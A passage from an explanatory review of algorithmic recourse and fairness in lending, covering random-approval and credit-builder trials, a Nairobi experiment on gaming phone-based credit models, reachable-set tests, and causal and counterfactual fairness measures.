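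In these trials, the loans changed borrowers' circumstances, mostly for the better, without requiring them to improve anything first. So random approval doesn't always leave people as they are. The simulation by Chien and colleagues measures net improvement only for recourse and would therefore miss a benefit like this.

The effect on credit scores matters most for people with no credit history. Being selected for random approval made people more likely to have a score, which about 10% of the sample lacked at the time, and it did not lower the scores of those who had one. At this lender, having a score raised an applicant's chance of approval by 19%. Random approval can therefore give people a credit record they couldn't get without a loan.

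Effects may differ in other markets. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access Using Randomized Supply Decisions to Estimate the Impacts* reports more mixed effects from a similar trial with small-business owners in the Philippines. Businesses shrank by cutting unproductive workers, and households put more into education but relied less on formal insurance.

### Marginal applicants and people rejected outright

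The South African trial gave the 705 egregious applicants no chance of a loan, so it produced no outcomes for 47% of the people the company rejected. Among marginal applicants, branch staff chose which of the selected ones to approve, so the 71.5% repayment rate covers only those whom staff were willing to approve. About 123 of the 325 selected applicants got a loan and repaid it. The repayment rate for all 325 could be anywhere from 38%, if none of the 153 whom staff turned down would have repaid, to 85%, if all of them would have.

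A trial like this can miss a mistakenly excluded group if the model underrates the group badly enough. In the earlier example with noisy records, the lender's estimate for the excluded group was only just below the approval line. A loan officer might well call these people marginal, and a trial would then reveal the mistake. But if the lender's data contain only the group's defaulters, the model predicts almost no repayments, and the group could be classed as egregious. The selection rule made this problem worse by favouring applicants with better scores, the opposite of what the inverse-probability lottery does.

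The results for marginal applicants can show that a lender has set its approval line too high, or that its scores rank people poorly near the line. Karlan and Zinman found some evidence of the second problem, since the company was poor at telling profitable loans from unprofitable ones among people with low scores. But to draw conclusions about the egregious applicants, the company would have to extrapolate from people it considered safer.

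Monedo's random sample, which covered applicants of every kind, suggests how far off such an extrapolation could be. Its bad rate was 66%, while 28.5% of the South African marginal loans were not fully repaid. The two lenders differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the difference between marginal and outright rejections, but it is a good reason not to assume that results for one group apply to the other.

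Even at this fairly high rate of random approval, outcomes for small groups would accumulate slowly. A group that made up 1% of the company's rejections would have had about 15 rejected members during the two-month trial. If they had the same chance of a loan as other rejected applicants, fewer than two would have got one. At that pace, the company would need almost five years to see 50 outcomes from the group.

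The company merged with a bank in 2005, before it could apply the results. The trial therefore can't show whether random approvals would have led to a better model, which is the main advantage claimed for them.

### Exploration in hiring, tested on past applications

Employers face the same problem when they choose whom to interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built an algorithm for screening CVs and tested it on recruitment data from a large American company. MIT Sloan, the business school, describes the three versions they compared:

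- The first learned from past hiring data and never updated.
- The second learned in the same way but added the results of new interviews as they came in.
- The third also updated, and added an *exploration bonus* to an applicant's score when it had little data on similar people.

The bonus works much as it does in LinUCB, the algorithm Kanamori and colleagues tested, but here it determines who gets an interview instead of which advice to give. Like Wei's lending policy, this method explores without selecting people at random.

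The exploring algorithm chose a more diverse group of applicants than the company had, and those applicants were more likely to receive an offer. The algorithms without an exploration bonus also improved the offer rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. So an algorithm can select more accurately than the existing process while giving some groups less chance to show what they can do.

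These results come from past applications, and the researchers did not randomly assign real applicants to different algorithms. The company's records also have selective labels, meaning they show outcomes only for applicants it interviewed, so the researchers have to estimate how anyone else the algorithm picks would have done. The researchers also found that exploration helps an algorithm notice when the quality of applicants changes, but they simulated those changes.

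Hiring is an imperfect guide to lending for two further reasons. An unsuccessful interview takes a few hours, while a lender can lose the whole loan in a default. Quality in hiring is also measured by offers, which the company itself decides to make. If interviewers are biased against a group, its members will do badly in interviews, and exploration will carry that bias into the model.

### Borrowing to build a credit record

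Someone without a credit history who is advised to build one could take out a *credit-builder loan*. The lender usually keeps the money in a locked account while the borrower makes monthly payments, and reports those payments to credit bureaus. The borrower receives the money at the end. The product is therefore closer to a savings plan than an ordinary loan, and lenders can offer it to people they would otherwise reject.

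In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (2022), Burke and colleagues report a randomised trial of a credit-building loan. The trial took place at a credit union in Missouri, according to J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials. The researchers could not make anyone borrow, so they randomly varied how strongly they encouraged people to take the loan. The trial began between October 2014 and February 2015. The researchers checked credit reports after 6, 12 and 18 months, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product on Credit Scores*.

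On average, the loan had no effect on people's credit scores or on their chance of having one, because it affected two groups in opposite ways. People who had no loans at the start became more likely to have a score, and their scores improved. Some people who already had loans fell behind on their other debts, apparently because they could not afford the new payments as well.

For the second group, a recommendation that sounded sensible made an actual outcome worse. It also harmed other lenders, who were paid late because of advice they hadn't given. The earlier calculation of how much effort recourse can justify leaves out this effect on other lenders. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* suggests that better screening of borrowers and changes to credit reporting could reduce the harm.

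The better result for people without loans is encouraging for recourse, since many people with no credit history also have no loans. It's less clear whether they became safer borrowers or only gained a better record. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product and Credit Counseling* reports no evidence that the loans made credit scores worse at predicting late payments. If the loans had inflated many people's scores without changing their behaviour, the scores might have become less accurate.

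The randomised comparison found that the loan had no average effect on scores. People who chose to take the loan saw their scores rise during the first six months, while the scores of those who didn't stayed about the same, but the borrowers were probably improving already. A lender looking only at these two groups would conclude that the loan worked. J-PAL suggests that taking the loan could itself be a useful signal to lenders.

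The borrowers' decision to act seems to have depended on something the lender doesn't record, such as a new job or a resolution to sort out their finances. This is a problem for methods that learn from people who follow recommendations, such as the one in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. A model trained on these borrowers would count improvement that would have happened anyway as an effect of the recommendation.

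### Telling people their scores

Showing people their credit scores is a lighter form of advice. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, tested this on more than 400,000 people with loans from Sallie Mae, an American student lender. Some borrowers received regular messages saying they could see their FICO score, the credit score many American lenders use, for free. They made fewer late payments than the comparison group, and their scores went up.

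Late payments are a real outcome for a lender, so the effect went beyond the score. An earlier version of *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2020) also found that people who received the messages were more likely to have a credit card or similar account. Having one can raise a score by itself, so these accounts may explain some of the increase in scores.

Delaware Business Now's *Study shows Sallie Mae customers who check credit score do a better* (2018) reports that the quarterly emails made people 65% more likely to look at their score. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't give the share who looked. It implies that at least 39% of the comparison group never looked, since otherwise the share in the emailed group would exceed 100%. Looking at a score takes a minute or two, much less effort than the changes recourse usually recommends.

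With 400,000 participants, the trial could detect effects too small to matter to any one borrower. The participants had already obtained a loan, and the messages did not tell them which changes would get them approved for another. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that information can change repayment than that recourse would help rejected applicants gain approval.

Behaviour can also improve without changing a person's credit score. *Nudging credit scores in the field*, a trial of text-message reminders in the United States, found that the reminders improved payment patterns among people with middling scores but did not change their scores. The researchers suggest that scores respond more slowly to good payments than to bad ones. The reminders lowered the scores of people who started with high scores, because more of their debts went to collection agencies.

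A delay like this is the opposite of gaming. An applicant might follow the lender's recommendation exactly, become safer to lend to, and still be rejected because the score doesn't yet reflect the change. The simulation by Chien and colleagues omits this delay because its lender sees every change by the next period.

### Changing phone habits to suit a model

Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere use data from applicants' phones to decide on small loans. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report of a fraudster who studied one lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. It also cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed getting bigger loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. Saving for that reason might be gaming, but it might also make people better able to repay.

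To measure such responses, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash instead. In some weeks, the app paid people for one action, such as each text they sent. In later weeks, it offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if a model predicted from their phone use that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

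The single-action weeks showed which habits were easy to change. For the same payment per action, the increase in texts sent was 49 times the increase in the number of people called during working hours. The researchers used these responses to build a *strategy-robust* model. For a habit with weight β in the model and difficulty c, they predicted a change of β ÷ c. They then chose the weights that would work best after everyone had made the predicted changes, which usually means relying less on habits that are easy to fake. Avasarala and colleagues also build responses into a model, but they assume how hard each feature is to change instead of measuring it.

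The standard model for income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. With estimated difficulties of 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, the formula predicts that a person would send 11 fewer texts and make 1.3 more calls per week, earning about five cents. The researchers assume that effort rises with the square of the change, so the effort would cost half of those earnings, or under three cents. People who saw this model's weights sent fewer texts and made more calls on average, but the estimates are too noisy to rule out chance.

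Across all the characteristics, people needed to know the model's weights to game it. When they knew only the characteristic, 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when they also saw the weights. The table gives the typical payment error, which is the difference between what the researchers paid and what they would have paid based on the true characteristic.

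| Model | Error when weights were hidden | Error when weights were shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard model's weights raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust model when disclosing the weights limited the increase to 9.3%. These results are relevant to recourse, which also has to reveal something about how the model works. The error rose partly because people differ in how easily they can game a model. Those at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th, so changes in phone habits reflected that ability as much as income.

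Participants in this experiment could change only their score, because the researchers recorded most of the true characteristics at the start and sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income. The experiment is therefore a real-world version of the gaming population in the simulation, and it can't show how often people would choose real improvement if it were available. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight note in an earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), that their model leaves out behaviour that causes the outcome.

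The results may also overstate how much damage disclosure usually does. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they favoured characteristics for which the standard and robust models differed, where gaming tends to matter more. The phone data were also weak predictors, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income.

Using their estimates of how hard each habit is to change, the researchers simulated retraining, which might seem easier than measuring that difficulty. After about four rounds, the retrained model performed nearly as well as the robust one, but then it got worse. The model that predicted intelligence ended up less accurate than it was before any retraining. Bechavod and colleagues showed that retraining can reveal which features are causes, but it can't do this for a model that uses only proxies.

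### How many people need to act

Chien and colleagues assume full compliance, which looks very optimistic given the field trials. In Nairobi, only about 970 of the 1,557 volunteers were still active in January 2020, despite weekly payments and reminders by text and phone. Compliance was also a problem for random approval in the South African trial, where staff refused to carry out almost half of the computer's approvals.

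Recourse can still be faster than a lottery when few people act. A rejected applicant's chance of approval through recourse in each period is the share of rejected applicants who carry out the recommended change, multiplied by the share of those changes the lender honours. In the causal population, the lender honours 80% of changes, so recourse is faster than a 10% lottery if more than 12.5% of rejected applicants act in each period, and faster than a 1% lottery if more than 1.25% do. If staff block 47% of the lottery's approvals, the 12.5% threshold falls to about 7%. In the gaming population, where the lender honours only 51% of changes, the threshold for a 10% lottery would be about 20% if staff did not interfere.

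This calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to act in each period. If only 30% of rejected applicants ever act, recourse can directly help at most that 30%, however long it runs. Over 12 periods, a lottery that approves 10% of the remaining applicants each period would approve about 72% of the group, and a 1% lottery about 11%. Recourse would also give the lender data only on the people who act. If they resemble the borrowers in Missouri who were already improving when they took the loan, the lender will overestimate how well the rest of the group would repay.

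## Whether excluded groups can afford the recommended changes

The break-even rule compares average effort with average gain, so it can favour recourse even if an excluded group needs far more effort than everyone else or can't act at all.

### When no possible change is enough

When Chien and colleagues lowered the ceiling on x₁ from 1.5 to 1, recourse could no longer end the exclusion. Suppose again that the model subtracts 2 for the group's marker. A member with x₂ = 1.2 then needs x₁ = 1.3 for approval, which only the higher ceiling allows. Someone outside the group with the same x₂ needs only −0.7. Although the ceiling applied to everyone, it mainly affected the people the model was wrong about. Chien and colleagues add that offering recourse may be unethical if a lender can't guarantee that everyone has access to it.

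A failed search for recourse doesn't prove that someone has none, because the software may not have looked everywhere. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a test that settles the question using a person's *reachable set*, meaning every combination of features the person could get to. The test has three steps:

1. List the limits on what people can change. Some limits link features together. For example, adding two years to an account history also adds two years to the person's age.
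2. Find the smallest change the limits allow, record the resulting profile, rule that change out, and search again until no changes are left.
3. Run the model on every recorded profile. If it rejects them all, the person has no recourse.

Reachable sets don't depend on the model, so a lender can build them once and use them to compare several models. The method works only for features with separate values, such as whole numbers or income bands.

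In an invented example, a model uses two facts about applicants: whether they have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but never back. The most accurate model rejects the 42 people for whom both are true and approves everyone else. None of the 42 can change either fact to get approved, although 15 of them would repay.

Kothari and colleagues ran the test on three credit datasets. The table shows the share of rejected people who had no recourse.

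| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These shares are probably too low for real applicants, because the researchers included only limits that nobody would dispute. Someone who can't work longer hours because they care for a parent still counts as able to work them.

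On the home equity data, the boosted trees and the random forest ranked people equally well, with an AUC of about 0.78, but more of the people the random forest rejected had no recourse. A lender could therefore help some applicants without losing accuracy by choosing the boosted trees.

The researchers also tested the recourse software of Ustun and colleagues, which Chien and colleagues used in their simulation. For the logistic regression on the home equity data, the software gave 41% of rejected people a recommendation that broke at least one of the limits. It can handle limits on single features but not limits that link several. When the researchers imposed only some simple limits, about 99% of people appeared to have recourse.

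Kothari and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't require running the model on every profile. If 5% of the known good borrowers in a dataset have profiles that an applicant could reach, any model that rejects fewer than 5% of the dataset's known good borrowers must approve at least one profile within the applicant's reach. But the theorem guarantees nothing for an excluded group if its members can't change their marker and the lender's data contain no repayers who have it, because the share within reach is then zero.

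### Fair recourse for groups and for individuals

People who have recourse may still face very different costs. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) proposes two ways to measure the difference. Let r(v) be the minimum cost of an action that gets person v approved, taking into account the action's effects on other features.

- **Group criterion.** The average of r(v) among rejected people should be the same in every protected group, such as men and women.
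- **Individual criterion.** For each person, r(v) should equal r(v′), where v′ is the same person if they had belonged to another group. To find v′, we change the group in the structural causal model, keep the person's hidden influences fixed, and recompute their other features.

Even when a lender's predictions are accurate, rejected people in one group can be further from approval than those in another. In one example, a lender approves everyone with above-average income, and these are exactly the people who deserve approval. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one are twice as spread out. The lender approves half of each group. The decisions also satisfy counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's group would not change the decision. Yet rejected people in the more spread-out group are on average 1.6 units of income short, compared with 0.8 in the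 other.

The group criterion also does not imply the individual one. If a hidden coin flip decides whether each person is approved, with heads required in one group and tails in the other, the changes needed for approval are equally difficult on average in both groups. But every rejected person would have been approved if they had belonged to the other group.

### Why distance from the approval line is not the cost

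An earlier measure of fair recourse compared how far rejected people in each group were from the approval line, without accounting for how changing one feature affects others. Suppose two applicants are both 1.5 points short. The first only has to raise x₁ by 1, because x₂ then rises by 0.5. The second sends any extra income to relatives, so raising x₁ doesn't raise x₂, and they have to make up the full 1.5 points directly. They score the same on this measure, although the second has to make a change 50% larger.

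Ignoring causal links does not always change the comparison between groups. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) derive a formula for logistic regression when everyone has the same linear causal links, each change takes everyone the same effort, and no limit restricts the changes people need to make. Under these conditions, accounting for the links divides everyone's effort by the same number. If women need 20% more effort than men as measured by distance, they also need 20% more once causal links are included. Distance becomes a misleading guide to which group needs more effort when links, effort per change or limits differ between people, or when the model is more complicated.

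von Kügelgen and colleagues compared the two measures on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records and is normally used to predict who earns over $50,000. They trained a model without sex, age or nationality, then took ten rejected people from each of the eight groups that these three attributes define. By distance, the largest gap was between older American men and older non-American women, where "older" means at least 38. By causal cost, it was between older American women and older non-American women.

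The largest individual gap involved an older non-American woman who worked 25 hours a week in sales without pay. Her lowest-cost route to approval was to work 92 hours a week, with a recourse cost of 67. If she had been an American man in the same age group, the lowest-cost route would have been a professional degree, with a recourse cost of 5.5.

Much of this gap comes from the units. The cost of 67 is the number of extra hours, so one more hour of work per week seems to count about the same as one more level of education. Few people would agree that a professional degree takes less effort than six extra hours a week. Still, a 92-hour week means more than 13 hours of work every day, so it's fair to say the woman had no realistic route to approval.

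### Changing the model or changing people's circumstances

A lender can satisfy the individual criterion by using only features that group membership doesn't affect, provided that each person would have the same possible actions in either group and would find them equally difficult. Limiting the features this way can make the model much less accurate. In one simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 65.5%.

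Accuracy recovered when the model also used the part of each remaining feature that group membership and the other recorded features don't explain. But calculating that part requires the true causal equations. Although a logistic regression built this way had no individual unfairness, the gap between the groups in the average effort needed for recourse rose from 0.50 to 0.90.

In the income example, changing the model can equalise recourse exactly only by approving everyone or no one. von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore suggest changing people's circumstances instead, for example through subsidies or tax breaks. They give a subsidy of 1.5 units to people in the more spread-out group who are more than 1.5 units below the approval line. The recipients remain below the line, so no decision changes, but the average shortfall in their group drops from 1.6 to about 0.9. The subsidy removes about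 85% of the gap between the groups and costs roughly 0.34 units per member of the more spread-out group.

Constraining the model makes the lender pay for fairer recourse, while a subsidy makes the public pay. A subsidy is easier to defend in this example because the lender's decisions are correct and the problem is the incomes. It's harder to defend for a group that a model has excluded by mistake, since the public would pay people to meet a standard that an accurate model wouldn't set. Correcting the model would remove the extra cost.

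### Who needs recourse in the first place

Both criteria look only at people who have been rejected. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, object that this ignores how many people in each group need recourse. If a lender rejects 1,000 people from one group and 100 from another group of the same size, equal costs per rejected person still put ten times as much total effort on the first. They propose two measures for each group:

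expected cost = average cost among rejected people × share rejected

social burden = average cost among rejected people who would repay × share of would-be repayers rejected

Social burden counts only effort that a perfect model would not have required. In Chien and colleagues' example with noisy records, the lender approves all 100 repayers who have a credit history and rejects all 110 who don't. The social burden is therefore zero for people with a history and equals the full average effort of recourse for people without one.

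Barrainkua and colleagues also developed MISOB, a training method meant to reduce this burden. It trains an ordinary model, finds the people with good outcomes whom the model rejects, and calculates what recourse would cost each of them. It then retrains with extra weight on the costliest cases and repeats the process. Person i gets the weight

1 + αN × (bᵢ ÷ total burden),

where N is the number of people, bᵢ is the person's burden, and α sets how much burden matters. With 1,000 people and α = 0.3, someone who bears 1% of the total burden counts as four people. MISOB never uses group membership, so a lender doesn't need to know which groups to protect.

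The researchers tested MISOB on the Adult data with a small neural network, three ways of generating recommendations, and ten random splits of the data. For the sex with the higher social burden, MISOB reduced that burden by 35% to 45%, depending on how they generated recommendations. Overall accuracy stayed at 81% or 82%. Among people with good outcomes, the approval rate for the worse-off sex rose from 32% to 55%.

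Some gaps between men and women grew even as both groups did better. With one recourse method, the gap in social burden rose from 0.04 to 0.21, although the higher of the two burdens fell from 1.29 to 0.79. Barrainkua and colleagues argue that a lower burden for everyone matters more than a small gap. A method they compared with MISOB illustrates why. It equalised approval rates for men and women with good outcomes, but it approved almost nobody of either sex, which also makes it a weak competitor for MISOB.

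The main difficulty for an excluded group is that measuring social burden requires knowing how rejected people would have turned out. The Adult data include everyone's outcome, but a lender's data lack outcomes for the people it rejected. In Chien and colleagues' simulation, the starting data contain no repayers from the excluded group, so MISOB would calculate a burden of zero for that group and give its members no extra weight. A lender would have to approve some of them, perhaps at random, before it could measure their burden.

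### What equal effort costs a lender

Fang and colleagues tested whether a lender could reduce differences in effort without losing much money. They matched two sources of American mortgage records from 2018 to get 9,195 loans with the borrower's sex and later payments. Women and men had almost the same average credit score (743 and 744) and default rate (about 7%), but women had lower average incomes and smaller loans. The lenders had approved all of these loans, so "rejected" here means the researchers' logistic regression would have turned the borrower down.

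The researchers trained models to satisfy common fairness measures, such as equal approval rates, but rejected women still tended to be further from approval than rejected men. When they compared the share of each sex below any given level of effort, the largest difference averaged 12.5 percentage points across five runs. The standard deviation was 9.3 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

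The model also rejected many good borrowers. It was right about 72% of the time on average, while approving everyone would have been right about 93% of the time. These figures imply that at least four in five of the people it rejected never defaulted. Most of the effort in the study is therefore social burden, as Barrainkua and colleagues use the term, and a less strict model might help women more than dividing that effort equally would.

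To narrow the gap, Fang and colleagues trained the model with a penalty on the difference in average effort between women and men. One version treated features as separate, and another used an estimated causal graph.

| Result | Features treated as separate | With causal links |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the average effort gap | About 60% at the largest penalty | Over 90% at every penalty tested |
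| Ability to rank borrowers | Roughly unchanged | Lower |
| Expected loss | Roughly unchanged | Higher |
| Loss in a very bad year | Slightly lower | Higher |
| Interest revenue | Lower | Roughly unchanged |
| Risk-adjusted return | Slightly lower, still positive | Lower, still positive |

Risk-adjusted return is revenue minus expected loss, divided by an estimate of further losses in a very bad year. The researchers calculated these losses from each model's predicted chances of default, not from actual defaults. Adding a fairness penalty changes those predictions, so it can change the measured loss on a loan even if the borrower repays the same amount. Actual repayments, which the researchers had for every loan, would have been a better test.

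The causal version's large reduction also overstates how similar the two groups became. At the smallest penalty, the gap in average effort fell by over 90%, but the largest difference between the two distributions fell only from 12.6 to 10.8 points. Two groups can have the same average effort even if one contains more people who need very little and more who need a great deal.

The results also depend on how the researchers weighted different kinds of effort. One rejected applicant with an income of $92,000 received five plans for approval. One plan required about $7,000 more income and another about $99,000 more, yet their effort scores were almost the same, at 0.1587 and 0.1602. The first plan required a larger rise in credit score, but only by eight points. All five plans also required adding a co-borrower, which may be easy for someone with a well-paid spouse and impossible for someone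 without one.

Fang and colleagues suggest that applicants could challenge unequal effort under the effects test in Regulation B. A 2026 rule removed that test, so applicants can't use it unless the courts overturn the rule.

### Whether fair predictions lead to fair recourse

In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) tested three common ways of making predictions fairer, all of which adjust the training data. They used the Adult dataset and four credit datasets, with three kinds of model and three ways of searching for recourse. For each protected group, they examined up to 50 rejected people, which gave 3,357 recommendations.

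One method gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rare in the data. It brought approval rates closer together in most cases, but the average gap in distance to approval rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Resampling the groups to even out their numbers raised it to 0.0125. These gaps are small. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and averages over all features, so for a model with 20 features, the first increase equals about 9% of one feature's range. The measure counts only gaps that disadvantage the less privileged group and records all others as zero, so random variation alone would produce a positive average.

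Cavus and Yardimci favour a third method, which adds or removes people near the approval line. It reduced the gap in how far recommendations took people past the line from 0.200 to 0.093, but that gap measures a safety margin more than effort. The method also overcorrected in some cases. On the Adult data, it raised women's approval rate under a logistic regression from 0.32 to 1.12 times men's. Among people with good outcomes, women became 1.77 times as likely as men to be approved, which is unfair by the study's own standard.

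The choice of search method mattered more than the choice of model. Copying the nearest approved person in the data put a larger burden on less privileged groups, probably because the data contain fewer approved people who resemble them. A method that can construct new profiles produced gaps between groups that were close to zero. The search method can therefore make recourse look unfair even if the model is not the cause.

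All three search methods in Cavus and Yardimci's study found a route to approval for every person. Yet Kothari and colleagues found that 22% to 31% of rejected people had no recourse in home equity records like those in one of the study's datasets. The results most likely differ because Cavus and Yardimci required only the protected feature to stay fixed. Comparing how difficult the recommended changes are on average is of little use if some of them are impossible.

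### Who should bear the cost

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that disadvantaged people need recourse most and have the least time and money to pursue it. Repeated decisions can make this worse. Fang and colleagues note that a refusal may deprive people of the cash they need to improve their finances, and that people who need more effort to reverse a refusal are less likely to succeed.

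When one group needs more effort to make the recommended changes, a gap in lending can open quickly. Under Kanamori and colleagues' assumption about effort, if people in one group have a 50% chance of completing a change in each period, people in a second group who face twice the effort have a 25% chance. If everyone who completes the change gets a loan, 12.5% of the first group would still be without one after three periods, compared with 42% of the second. The lender would also see fewer loan outcomes from the second group, so it would take longer to correct any mistake about that group.

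A subsidy would address the shortage of money, and lenders could fund it as well as the public. A lender that gains from an applicant's improvement could pay part of the cost by lowering the interest rate or contributing towards the applicant's debts. But the lender would have no such incentive to pay for changes that only correct for its own mistake about the group.

A recourse guarantee matters most to people who can't afford a second attempt. It doesn't lower the cost of the change, and it doesn't help people who can't make any change.

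Random approval moves much of the cost to the lender, which seems reasonable when the lender's own model caused the exclusion. Borrowers who default still bear some of the cost, and poorer borrowers are less able to absorb it. A lender could use the reachable-set test to offer guaranteed recourse to applicants who have an affordable route to approval and reserve random approval for those who don't.

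## The argument for using causal knowledge in fairness

An affordable route to approval is worth much more if the change also makes someone a safer borrower, and that depends on what causes repayment. The case for using causal knowledge to choose between fairness measures has three steps:

1. A fairness measure is an intervention. Recourse, subsidies and new approval rules all change something in order to get a better result.
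2. Correlations in past data don't reveal what an intervention will do, because they describe people whom nobody had tried to change.
3. Two populations can produce identical data and still need opposite measures.

*Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) similarly argues that fair predictions address injustice only indirectly. If past mistreatment makes a group more likely to default, a prediction that leaves out the mistreatment doesn't undo it.

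### Two towns with the same data

Suppose a lender works in two towns, each with 1,200 newcomers. In both towns, 300 newcomers have savings, and 80% of them repay. The other 900 have no savings, and 40% of them repay. The lender knows this because it once approved everyone for a year. It now approves only people with savings, which excludes most newcomers.

In the first town, savings cause repayment because they cover the bills in a bad month, and steady work makes no difference. In the second town, savings make no difference, but steady work leads people both to save and to repay. Of the newcomers with steady work, 90% repay, compared with 30% of the rest. Steady work is held by 250 of the 300 savers and 150 of the 900 others. So 225 + 15 = 240 of the savers repay, as do 135 + 225 = 360 of the others, the same numbers as in the first town. The lender has no record of anyone's work, so its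 data are the same in both towns.

The table shows how many of the newly approved borrowers would repay under two possible measures.

| Measure for newcomers without savings | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Give them savings, then approve them all | 80% | 40% |
| Ask for payslips and approve those with steady work | 40% | 90% |

If the lender breaks even at a 60% repayment rate, each measure works in one town and loses money in the other. The lender couldn't learn which town it was in from a million more records of savings and repayment, but it probably could from a small experiment. If it gave savings to 50 newcomers chosen at random and then lent to them, about 40 would repay in the first town and about 20 in the second.

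Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a similar limit for explanations. In their hypothetical example, two applicants who differ only in their group both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. The decisions are equally fair, but if the model had rejected both applicants, this difference could have led to different advice. They state that without causal assumptions, nobody can use observational data to establish whether explanations are fair.

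The three-step argument is weaker for measures that leave people as they are. To decide whether to lend to newcomers without savings, the lender only needs their current repayment rate, which is 40% in both towns. The lender could learn that rate from a lottery, without a causal graph. Causal knowledge matters most when a measure changes people's circumstances or the terms of their loans.

### Matching the measure to the feature

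A feature's place in the causal graph suggests which measure to try.

| Position of the feature | Example | Measure it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A cause the applicant can change | Existing debt | Recourse, with help if the change is expensive |
| A cause the lender controls | Size and length of the loan | Offer different terms |
| A stand-in for an unrecorded cause | Retirement account in place of income | Record the cause itself |
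| An effect of the outcome | GitHub activity, if skill produces it | Don't recommend changing it |
| A feature nobody can act on | A fixed group marker | Approve some people at random |

The example of an effect comes from hiring because few features in lending are pure effects of repayment. Repayment happens after the application, so it can't cause anything recorded on the form. Features that look like effects, such as a record of paying phone bills on time, usually share a cause with repayment, which makes them proxies.

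The table is only a starting point. If a person can't change a feature that most people can, they need the measure in the last row. A feature can also have more than one position. For example, late payments on other debts are a sign of trouble, and the late fees also make the next payment harder.

### Counterfactual fairness

Causal models can also define what a fair decision is. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be a protected attribute such as race, X the person's other recorded features, U the hidden background factors, and Ŷ the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if

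P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. The subscript A←a′ means that we set the person's group to a′ in the structural causal model and recompute their other features, as in the individual criterion for fair recourse.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to that race. A driver of that race whose taste is 3 then has an aggressiveness of 2. A regression that uses both taste and race subtracts the 1, so it charges this driver the same as an equally aggressive driver of another race. A regression that uses taste alone charges this driver more, so removing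 race from the model makes it unfair.

As with fair recourse, the simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that group membership doesn't affect, but this can make a model much less accurate. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes another method, which averages a person's actual and counterfactual predictions, weighted by the probability of each group. If the two predictions are 0.4 and 0.6 and the groups are equally likely, the person gets 0.5 whichever group they belong to.

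This could help an excluded group. The lender may have no repayment records for the group's members but plenty for people like their counterfactual selves, and the definition requires it to treat the members as it would treat those counterfactual selves. If group membership has no effect on repayment, this requirement corrects the mistake without effort from applicants or loans approved at random.

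But if membership does affect repayment, equal treatment can lead to bad loans. Kusner and colleagues discuss a world in which prejudiced employers turn down members of a group, who then default more often because they have no job. Counterfactual fairness requires the lender to ignore that part of the risk, but the borrower still has to make the payments. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) illustrates the problem with an applicant who would repay in one group but not in the other. A counterfactually fair lender gives the applicant the same chance of a loan in either group, and in the group where the applicant can't repay, they end up with a worse credit score.

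### Allowing some effects and blocking others

Some effects of group membership may seem legitimate and others not. *Path-specific fairness* blocks only the ones we object to. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, define it as

E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W].

D is the decision, W is the set of features we use to compare people, and Π is the set of causal paths we want to block. D_{Π,A,a′} is the decision a person would get if we changed their group to a′ along those paths only. If Π contains every path and W contains every recorded feature, this becomes counterfactual fairness.

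Their example is a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores both through academic preparation and directly, for instance through access to test coaching. The college might accept the effect through preparation but object to the direct one.

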